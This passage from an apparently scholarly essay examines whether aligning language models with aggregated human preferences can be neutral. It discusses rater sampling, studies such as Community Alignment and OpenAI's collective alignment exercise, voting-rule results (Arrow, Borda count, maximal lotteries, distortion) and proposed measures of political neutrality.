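Neither study could trace a model's opinions back to particular raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the connection experimentally in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models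 trained on white participants' ratings scored nearly 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings.

These effects are real but modest, and people within each group also disagreed a great deal. The result for emotional awareness is hard to interpret because a single AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the answers, though the researchers checked its scores against experts' judgements. If Black and white participants have different ideas of what emotional awareness is, the scores measure how closely each model matched the standard GPT-4o-mini applied, and each group might still prefer the model trained on its own ratings.

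*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found less difference between groups. In the study, 550 raters chose between two actions in a range of scenarios. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders favoured actions showing a particular trait at similar rates. This is good news for developers with small rater pools, but similar averages can hide disagreement about particular cases. Devout and secular raters within any of these groups could also differ.

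### Answers that nobody offers

Recruiting religious raters achieves little if they see only secular answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one about healing taking time. If the model writes only secular replies, raters can choose only among those, and the data won't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

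The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, three of the answers fell at different points on one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. The fourth answer was a Llama model's default response.

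People in every country varied widely, with the largest number near the middle. The researchers then collected answers to the same requests from 21 leading models. The English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, a region that matched only 41% of people's preferences. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned the other way.

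The other 59% were not all traditionalists, since many people chose a mixture of answers or preferred balanced ones. Each person also made only a limited number of choices on each scale, so chance accounts for some of the spread. There is stronger evidence that the models' answers were narrow, which affects what developers can learn. When a model wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer.

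Zhang and colleagues raised the figure to 60% by asking the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any. Answers from one model prompted this way were better for learning people's different preferences than ordinary answers from 21 models. The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

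Their success supports the view that developers can correct such faults without a theory of the good. But somebody still has to check whether the range of answers is wide enough, and the result depends on which differences they look for. On a scale from religious to secular, an answer that tells a nun to obey her superior and one that tells her to follow her conscience before God might both count as religious.

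### When OpenAI asked the public

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI compared its written specification, the Model Spec, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom lived in the US. OpenAI showed them prompts where the right behaviour seemed open to debate, with four possible answers to each, and asked them to rank the answers and explain why. Participants had to read English, but they could write their explanations in their own language. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants had not read.

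People agreed with the reasoning model about 80% of the time. They agreed with it often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI drafted changes based on the disagreements and then reviewed them internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, one change clarified that the models may write persuasive political content about any politician or party for a broad audience, provided it doesn't manipulate particular people or groups by exploiting their characteristics. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined to allow this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI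 said this matched its intentions but postponed it until it had better safeguards. In October it announced that it would allow such content, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision against critics, as reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for refusing tailored political content, since it could defend the refusal without claiming that any way of life is better than another. The survey was a strange way to settle the question about erotica, because if adults have authority over what they read in private, they don't need a thousand strangers to approve it. The public has a stronger claim to be heard about safeguards for children or effects on other people, but participants judged the answers without weighing these trade-offs.

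The exercise also left most of the power with OpenAI, which chose the prompts, generated the answers and decided which changes to accept. It concentrated on preferences that were common across the sample, so a conviction held by only a few people was unlikely to lead to a change. It did not ask participants whether the proposed wording reflected what they meant. The reasoning model's verdicts were also uncertain, because the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation and the model had already learned from data about human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges these limits, but *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. That is a lot to expect of them when OpenAI can reject the results.

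### Who the relevant public is

Someone who defends preferences as neutral can reply that these are faults in sampling. A developer who hears from too few old people or frequent worshippers can recruit more of them, as pollsters do, without deciding whether a devout life is better than a secular one. It can translate its questions, pay people for their time and offer a wider range of answers. The studies support this reply up to a point, since larger samples chose better models in PRISM and one simple instruction greatly widened the range of answers in Community Alignment. (How much each group should count once it is in the sample is a separate problem.)

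But a sample can represent only a particular population, and the developer has to choose which. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the company's models should meet the needs of users and developers while advancing its mission to benefit all of humanity. These aims point to different samples. The US has about 4% of the world's people, so a sample of 1,000 drawn in proportion to world population would include about 40 Americans, compared with more than 300 in OpenAI's exercise. If OpenAI included so many because Americans use its products heavily, it was treating users as the relevant public. A government providing a chatbot for its own services might reasonably choose its citizens instead.

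Choosing whose preferences to collect is usually a decision about who is entitled to a say, rather than about what makes a life good. A devout user and a secular user could both accept that the people who use a system should shape it, or that everyone it affects should. The choice can have a neutral justification, but the developer must give one. A company would fail neutrality of aim if it surveyed its users instead of a worldwide sample because it expected the worldwide sample to want more religious answers, even if it sampled its users carefully.

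The principle that everyone affected should have a say is attractive because many people are affected by AI systems they never use. A job applicant may be denied an interview because of an employer's AI assistant, and a survey of the assistant's users would not include her. But people disagree about what counts as being affected. A believer may think a blasphemous story wrongs her even if she never reads it, whereas most liberals would say it is none of her business. The developer can't settle this by asking everyone affected, because it first has to decide whether the believer is one of them.

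Abortion makes this especially difficult. When the Christian girl asks a chatbot what to do, someone who believes that life begins at conception thinks the answer affects a person who cannot take part in any survey. Others think there is no such person yet. A developer who surveys only women who might face the decision, or only adults in general, designs the survey as if the first view were false, without having refuted it. Counting the unborn as people whose interests someone must represent would assume that the first view is true.

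Children are easier to identify but awkward to include. PRISM admitted only adults, as studies of this kind usually do, partly because children cannot give consent in the same way. Yet the ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework has a large stake in how a chatbot advises his parent or tutors him. A developer could ask older children directly, but for younger ones it has to rely on adults' views of what is good for them. Most liberals accept this paternalism towards children. But parents disagree about whether a good upbringing teaches obedience or independence, so the developer also has to choose which adults to ask.

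A developer can't ask future people what they prefer. It might try to protect their freedom to form their own views, which is probably the least partisan way to consider them, but that principle would come from the developer rather than from future people's preferences.

### Structured values and the people who supply them

Structured methods also have to recruit participants. The moral graph was built from the responses of 500 Americans, and its rules can't rank a value that none of them expressed. If one adult in 5,000 has taken religious vows, a random sample of 500 has less than a 10% chance of including even one.

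If such a person does take part, though, her reasons may count for more than a single vote would. Other participants can recognise something important in a nun's account of her vow and endorse it, even if they would never have thought of it themselves, but her choices would barely affect the result in a set of 100,000 comparisons. Small samples of structured values therefore have an advantage, provided the other participants are willing to learn from her and do not just mark her value as less wise.

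Another OpenAI study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), tested values written as text. It used criteria that participants in the collective alignment exercise had rated and in some cases written. The full collection preserves conflicting views. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and the researchers say it often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

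One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list included requests to explain the relevant Islamic context and to omit moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version left out both and told the model to mention how polygyny affects gender equality. That may well be good advice, but a Senegalese user who asked a narrow economic question might feel that the answer reflected other people's concerns.

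The criteria applied reasonably well to other people. Hitzig and colleagues recruited 297 new participants from 31 countries and had them rank new answers to some of the prompts. When the criteria favoured one answer over another, the new participants agreed a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The original participants agreed about as often. The criteria therefore captured something that people outside the original group also cared about, but they left much of the disagreement unexplained.

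A company can avoid sampling by writing the principles itself, but it then has to choose its sources. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's original 2022 constitution drew on Western liberal-democratic sources, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Google's AI principles. Users can at least read such a document and argue for changes, but they have no comparable text to dispute when a model is trained on the judgments of 40 anonymous raters.

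## How preferences are combined

After recruiting the right people, a developer still has to combine their conflicting choices into one behaviour. If some raters want a prayer in an answer about grief and others don't, a shared model still has to give the next bereaved user an answer. Someone who defends aligning AI with preferences would like an aggregation rule that makes the model's behaviour depend only on what people prefer.

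### Arrow's theorem

When there are only two options, majority voting comes close to being a neutral way to combine preferences. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, always produces a result (possibly a tie) and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie.

With three answers, majorities can contradict each other. Suppose one rater ranks the answers A > B > C, a second B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever answer the developer picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

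The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that take people's rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, and produce one collective ranking. He asked for two things:

1. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too (the Pareto principle again).
2. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put any other option.

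Arrow proved that the only rule that meets both conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Unlike Sen's theorem, Arrow's doesn't involve rights.

The theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad or that every set of preferences causes trouble. A developer can avoid its result by using information beyond rankings, such as how strongly people feel, or by letting the model choose among answers at random. But the developer has to give up something, and people's preferences about the answers don't determine what that should be.

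### The voting rule in a reward model

Ordinary reward-model training gives up Arrow's second condition, usually without anyone having decided to. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when the training data omit things that affect raters' choices, as faith or income may. They proved that training with the Bradley-Terry formula then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

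The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, it works because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the final scores rank the answers by their actual average win rates.

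Suppose 100 raters compare three replies to a user whose father has died. Answer A gives practical advice, B gives the same advice and adds a short prayer, and C gives only the prayer. Sixty raters rank them A > B > C, and forty rank them B > C > A. These are the win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
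| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival 60 to 40, so it would win under majority voting. But everyone prefers B to C, which gives B the highest sum, so training on evenly sampled pairs favours B. Fitting the formula to these numbers puts B's score about 0.3 points above A's. The reward model therefore predicts that raters will choose B over A about 58% of the time, although 60% of them choose A.

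If the developer drops C because a bare prayer seems unhelpful, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins, although no rater has changed her mind about A or B. So whoever chooses which answers raters compare can affect whether bereaved users get a prayer, even if the raters never see that choice being made.

A can win even if C doesn't disappear. Halpern and colleagues give a more general version of the theorem, in which each opponent counts according to how often it comes up. B then wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn for comparison. If the chatbot writes four slightly different versions of A for every one B and one C, C's share falls to a sixth and A wins. This could easily happen, since language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same few answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling seldom yields a traditional answer.

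Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. Someone then has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates. If that definition counts all prayers as near-duplicates, a Catholic prayer and a Muslim one will share the weight of a single answer.

Another step that looks like routine data cleaning can change the winner. According to the same survey, many prominent developers replace the raters' split on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. This turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests and B wins only one, so A ranks first.

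Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the sixty pretend to like C better than B, B's sum falls to 0.8, C's rises to 1.0, and A wins with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The later stages of training can turn a narrow lead into near-uniform behaviour. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give A or B, and reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's probability by exp(10 × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. B's lead of 0.3 points makes it about 20 times as likely as A. The model therefore gives B, the answer with the prayer, about 95% of the time, although raters split only 60–40.

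*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that alignment methods of this kind are not "value-neutral", because each contains a rule for collective decisions. That is correct, but the value may be a view about fair voting rather than about how to live.

### When everyone agrees

A rule that overrides a unanimous preference would be hard to defend as deference to anyone. The Borda count never overrides one, but a real reward model may. It has to score answers nobody has rated, so it relies on features that many answers share and cannot score each answer independently.

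In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple case in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training adjusts only the weights. They proved that Bradley-Terry training, and a broad family of similar methods, can produce a model that ranks one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

The proof uses three answers, a near-copy of each, and two camps with opposite views. The larger camp ranks answer a first and answer c near the bottom, and the smaller camp does the reverse. Both camps slightly prefer c′, the near-copy of c, to c. For example, c′ might add the number of a bereavement helpline. Training sets the weights mainly to fit the camps' large disagreement, and those weights put c above c′ even though both camps prefer c′.

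Ge and colleagues show that, in their setting, every rule that uses only the majority's verdict on each pair of answers sometimes overrides a unanimous preference. They propose a rule that never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. The rule gives first place to the answer with the most head-to-head wins among those the model can rank first, then fills each later place in the same way.

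The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Ge and colleagues assume that the developer knows every rater's full ranking, so more data would not prevent the failure. Their assumption that the features are fixed is more restrictive, because developers often train the features too, but Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a training algorithm, also limited to weighted sums, that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the standard method on both artificial and real data.

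A liberal might accept overriding unanimous preferences to protect people's rights, as in Sen's case of the two men and the novel. The failure here, however, protects nobody. It is a technical fault that developers can work on without taking sides on religion or fairness.

### What comparisons leave out

Developers might avoid choosing between voting rules by aiming for whatever satisfies people most on average, but comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers would each lose 1 unit of satisfaction from the information, while the other 20% would each gain 10. Including it would raise average satisfaction by 1.2 units, but the chatbot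 learns to leave it out.

Training sometimes ranks answers by average satisfaction, for instance when raters' satisfaction varies around the average in the same way for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much satisfaction a method can lose in this way. They assume that each user's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1. Each user chooses between answers by her own Bradley-Terry formula, with β setting how reliably she picks the one she likes better. A method's distortion is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average it delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half of what was possible. The results depend on this quantity:

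D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below D. In the proof, a small minority loves one answer and a large majority mildly prefers all the others. If the groups are the right sizes, every comparison splits evenly, and no rule can identify the answer the minority loves.

The maximal lotteries rule has a distortion of exactly D. It chooses a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average, and the corresponding training method is Nash learning from human feedback. The Borda count's distortion is at most D² and, for large β, at least about β, or twice D.

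At β = 5, a user who is fully satisfied with one answer and not at all with another picks the satisfying answer more than 99% of the time. D is then about 2.5. Maximal lotteries would guarantee users at least 39% of the best possible average satisfaction. The upper bound for the Borda count guarantees only 16%.

Developers also usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that with this limit, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. If the developer chooses the two answers in a pair together rather than independently, the distortion may have no upper bound that depends only on β. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of D in both cases. The example of exponential growth is unusual because raters mostly see an answer that the original model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion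 can get when raters see answers in the proportions the model produces.

These are worst cases, so they don't show that today's chatbots deliver a small fraction of the satisfaction they could. Rawls would also reject the measure. To say that one student gains ten times as much from the grant information as another loses, someone has to put both students' satisfaction on a common scale. Gölz and colleagues assume such a scale to prove their results, but a liberal who doubts it exists can't simply adopt average satisfaction as the neutral standard for judging voting rules.

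### Other rules and their ideals

The main alternatives to the Borda count give different results for the bereaved user:

| Rule | Ideal of fairness | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Prefer what does well against many alternatives | B |
| Majority contests | The larger side should prevail in each comparison | A |
| Maximal lotteries | No other mixture should beat the one chosen | A |
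| Protecting the worst-off group | No group should do worse than it has to | B |
| Proportional methods | A group's influence should match its size | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
| Several models | Each group should get what suits it | A for the sixty, B for the forty |

Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count tends to select compromises that no group strongly opposes. Critics complain that this rewards bland answers. Majority contests, by contrast, can give the forty their last choice so that the sixty get their first choice instead of their second. Maximal lotteries also choose A with certainty here, because A beats every rival. They choose among answers at random only when majority preferences form a cycle, as in the three-rater example above, where they would choose each answer a third of the time.

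Methods that protect the worst-off group try to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. If rankings are a fair guide to satisfaction, B wins because the forty rank it first and the sixty rank it second, whereas the forty rank A last. This aim resembles Rawls's view that inequalities must benefit those who have least, though Rawls was concerned with primary goods rather than satisfaction. Someone has to decide which groups count. If the developer compares only men with women, or Republicans with Democrats, it won't notice whether a smaller group, such as nuns, is dissatisfied. If every small group counts, one that detests nearly everything could determine the answer for everyone.

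Ideals such as equality may require more information than developers collect. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Halpern and colleagues report that developers can't tell from a single comparison per rater which of two answers has the more equal benefits. Under fairly mild conditions, they can learn enough about the different types of rater from two comparisons each to pursue any such ideal. So a developer that wants to protect people who would lose a lot must plan for this when collecting the data.

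Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a proportional method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They point out that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a model trained by either the standard method or Nash learning will always give the first, unless training limits how far the model can move. Their method instead estimates the largest share of people who could rank each answer first. That share can't exceed the share who prefer the answer in its least successful head-to-head comparison. In the example with answers A, B and C, the upper limits are 60%, 40% and zero, and the model gives answers in those proportions.

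Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both guarantee every group a minimum share relative to its size and always choose an answer that beats all its rivals. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, recommendations from standard training beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but at least one group's favourite was never recommended. The proportional method won only 60% of the time, but it recommended every group's favourite at least about half as often as the group's size would justify. They found the same trade-off with a small language model, though it was less clear when another AI system had to judge which group an answer belonged to.

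A lottery suits film recommendations better than advice about grief. If the model doesn't know who is asking, 60% of secular users and 40% of religious users will get their favourite answer. That is 52% of all users, compared with 60% if the model always gave A, the answer secular users prefer. The lottery gives the religious minority's favourite answer 40% of the time, but often to secular users.

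Several models, or one model that adapts to the user, could in principle give everyone the answers they like best. Halpern and colleagues describe ways to do this, including training a separate reward model for each group and showing users a range of answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues make a more modest suggestion, to train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which shows where raters probably disagree. A developer could use it to find questions where the chatbot should ask what the user wants.

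### The rule behind the moral graph

People who collect structured values also need a rule for combining them. Klingefjord and colleagues don't want an "aggregative" rule because they think averaging values, or choosing the most popular, ignores the situations in which people hold them and the way people's values improve with experience. They say the result would be "the fat middle of wisdom" rather than its leading edge. They compare their method to Wikipedia, where a large group works on one shared structure and ultimately approves of it.

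But the method does aggregate votes. A majority of voters determines whether an arrow runs from one value to another, and PageRank then uses the arrows to pick the winning values. The method is based on the ideal that people should defer to those they consider wiser, which the researchers openly prefer to giving everyone equal influence on the result.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly, because participants judge which values are wiser in a given context instead of ranking them all. Klingefjord and colleagues hope this extra information will help overcome some impasses in social choice theory. But a similar problem remains, because PageRank passes support along the arrows, so a value can gain from having more values below it. If the software had failed to merge two similar cards about discipline, and both pointed to "Igniting Curiosity", that value would probably have scored higher without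 anyone thinking it wiser than before.

The participants' judgements produced one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows when they combined the results. In about 4% of cases, they could find no value that reconciled a conflict, so they left the graph without a recommendation for those cases. They expect cycles where one side can gain only if another loses, and they suggest resolving these by voting or by building separate personalised models. A developer who collects preferences has the same options.

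### Neutral about the good, partisan about fairness

A defender of preferences can accept all this and reply that choosing a voting rule requires a view about fairness, not about the good life. Devout and secular users can argue over whether the majority should prevail or each group should get a share without having to claim that their own way of life is better. The rules can also be impartial. If every rater swapped A and B in her ranking, the Borda count and majority voting would swap them in the result. Larmore and Patten never claimed to be neutral about fairness, since liberalism is largely a theory of what fairness requires.

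I think this reply meets the objection that every voting rule contains a theory of the good. A developer can give a neutral justification for any of the rules in the table, but would still violate neutrality of aim by switching from the Borda count to majority verdicts to get rid of the prayers.

The reply is weaker where the same people lose every time. Suppose 5% of raters are devout, and on 1,000 kinds of question they want one answer while everyone else wants another. Majority voting never gives them the answer they want, and the developer could have predicted this before collecting any data. In Patten's town, softball players and cricketers had the same right to use the field, but the cricketers couldn't raise a team. Majority voting is more like a town that votes every morning on which game everyone will play. The cricketers have an equal vote but never play cricket, even when they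 have enough players, so the town hardly accommodates the two games equally.

Defenders can say that minorities lose votes in every democracy. That is a good answer when everyone has to live with the same decision, such as whether the chatbot will explain how to make a poison, but a weaker one when the developer could easily give different people different replies, as with the two brides' vows or a devout widow and a secular one.

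The Borda count wouldn't reliably protect the devout either. It helped them in the example because the secular majority also preferred B to C. But a reply written from within Orthodox Judaism might greatly please Orthodox mourners and put off most other raters, so it could easily lose to a vague reply about spirituality that hardly any believer wants. Demanding ways of life that seem strange to outsiders are likely to do badly under a rule that favors broadly acceptable replies.

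Some ideals of fairness also depend more on ideas of the good than the reply implies. Giving more weight to stronger preferences seems fair to the student who needs a grant. But some religious traditions teach people to want less and to accept what comes. A nun who has spent thirty years giving up her own will may report only mild preferences, and a rule based on intensity would give her less influence because she had succeeded in following that teaching.

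Even if every rule on the list has a neutral justification, someone has to choose one. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) examines this choice in AI systems that make recommendations to groups. If a family tells a chatbot which films each of them likes and asks it to pick one, it could choose the film with the highest total score or the one its least happy member would dislike least. If it names a film without asking which rule they prefer, it has chosen the rule for them. The family can easily tell it which rule to use, but users of a shared chatbot seldom get that chance. The developer should at least tell them which rule it used and why it considers that rule fair to the people who lose.

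## Whether neutrality can be approximated and measured

A defender of aligning AI with preferences can admit that question wording, sampling and voting rules all bias the result, and reply that neutrality comes in degrees. No referee is perfectly impartial, but some are much more impartial than others, and we still expect them all to try. On this view, a developer should get as close to neutrality as it can, and falling short is no reason to adopt a theory of the good instead.

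Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, make this reply about politics. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they think no AI system can fully achieve it. A moderate answer isn't neutral, because moderates are a political camp too. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. The ideal itself favours people who value tolerance. There are also technical obstacles, such as biased training data and the element of chance in what a chatbot writes, which can make a model one-sided in a particular conversation even if it is neutral on average. But they quote Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and conclude that developers should approximate it. (Raz is an odd ally, since he was a perfectionist.)

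Their argument leaves room for neutrality of justification, which they grant may be possible for someone who accepts that it rests on values such as tolerance. Patten and Larmore both admit to relying on such values. Neutrality of effects is harder to defend. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), Rawls thought it impossible and considered it futile to try to counteract institutions' effects on which ways of life flourish.

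### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques for approximating neutrality, four of which apply to a single answer. If a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, a chatbot can refuse to answer, avoid the question by stating the current minimum wage, set out all the reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as biased.

Three more techniques concern a system's behaviour across many conversations. Under "uniform neutrality", the system answers the same way whoever is asking. Under "reflective neutrality", it mirrors each user's own leanings. Under the third, the developer publishes the system's biases, perhaps on a label like those on food. The last technique applies to the whole range of AI systems on offer, which might be neutral overall if people could choose among systems with different biases.

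The researchers rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control it gives the user, and none does well on all five. Refusing is safe, clear and fair, but it isn't useful. Setting out all the reasonable views is useful and fair, but it makes answers long, can make weak arguments look as good as strong ones, and requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable. Uniform neutrality falls short only on user control. Reflective neutrality gives users that control, but the researchers mark it down on fairness and safety, partly because it may reinforce people's existing biases.

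Measuring neutrality by degrees is harder when the measures conflict. Uniform neutrality requires the same answer for everyone, while reflective neutrality requires answers that differ between users. A developer who personalises a chatbot moves towards reflective neutrality and away from uniform neutrality, so aiming to be "as neutral as possible" doesn't settle whether to personalise. Dai and Xiao would keep conflicting measures side by side, because each records what some people mean by neutrality. They point out that in research on algorithmic fairness, models can often come close to meeting several criteria that they can't all meet exactly. That is encouraging where criteria conflict only at the margin, but uniform and reflective neutrality conflict more directly. A liberal who wants AI to follow each user's own preferences therefore needs a reason to choose reflective neutrality over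 uniform neutrality.

Fisher and colleagues also tested several models, now old, on questions about American politics, after deciding which technique suited each type of question. On political opinion questions, they wanted models to set out several views. GPT-4o did so 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21% of them. On questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. Most liberals would agree that these questions call for a direct answer. But the Declaration includes a right to change one's religion, which some believers reject, so the test penalises a model for being even-handed between liberals and those believers.

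### Equal approval

In February 2025, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI published Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, which proposes a definition that people can test by survey. Under this definition, an answer to a controversial question is neutral when the same percentage of people on each side say that it fairly includes their view, and that percentage is as high as possible. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval".

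The model for neutrality is Wikipedia. Under its policy, the parties to a dispute should agree that an article presents their views accurately, even if they don't agree with each other. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind. Such a system would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade someone.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned the definition into a procedure. The procedure first discards any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From the answers that remain, it chooses the one with the smallest difference |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval of an answer. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

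They tested it on 20 American controversies, such as gun control and student debt. For each, they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to heavily loaded, and collected eight answers to each question. Five were the ordinary answers of different companies' models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one arguing for each side, and a balanced one that gave each side a paragraph of equal length. The researchers then asked 7,434 Americans where they stood on four of the issues and had them rate one answer on each, without telling them which model wrote it. On the rating scale, 0.5 means neither approving nor disapproving, and 0.75 means agreeing with the statement "I approve of this AI response". These are the averages over all 20 issues:

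| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues. Grok's ordinary answers pleased the two sides almost as equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

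People's approval usually fell by less than 10% when they read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26%. When participants rated whether an answer was fair, rather than whether they approved of it, the average drop was 2% or less. So people seem able to recognise fair treatment in an answer they would not have chosen, which is what Stray's original proposal relied on.

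This is good evidence for the claim about degrees. On this measure, the gap between the sides in GPT's answers fell from 0.12 to 0.01. But it fell because the researchers gave the model written instructions and both sides' arguments, not because anyone trained it on more preferences. A developer who prefers written principles could use this result to defend them.

### Which sides count

Equal approval is based on preferences about answers, so it shares some of their problems. The participants were Americans on a paid survey platform who rated answers to other people's questions. The researchers had to raise the pay to recruit enough conservatives.

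The result also depends on which sides the researchers count. Suppose one answer about assisted dying scores 0.7 with both supporters and opponents of legalisation, but 0.2 with people who think both camps are wrong to discuss death as a matter of rights. Another answer scores 0.6 with all three groups. The first answer is the neutral one if the researchers count only supporters and opponents, but the second is if they also count the third group. In the 2026 study, GPT wrote the balanced answer for two sides, and it did well with both, but the researchers did not measure its approval among people who would have divided the issue differently.

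Stray calls the choice of sides a vulnerability, and thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides with a method that guarantees a place to any like-minded group above a certain size. With five sides, the threshold is a fifth of the population, so smaller groups such as nuns and Orthodox Jews would have no guarantee.

Requiring equal approval can also reward the side that is harder to please. Suppose each side's approval equals the share of the answer that presents its case, so approval is equal when each side gets half. If one side instead gives only half as much approval for the same share, that side must get two-thirds of the answer for approval to be equal. Stray and colleagues start from equality because symmetry is a familiar standard of fairness, but they accept that other ways of balancing approval may sometimes be better.

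### Developers' own tests

AI companies also measure neutrality, but they define it differently. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. A model scores well if it answers both with similar depth, engagement and evidence. This standard is close to neutrality of treatment. Across 1,350 pairs of requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Llama 4 66%.

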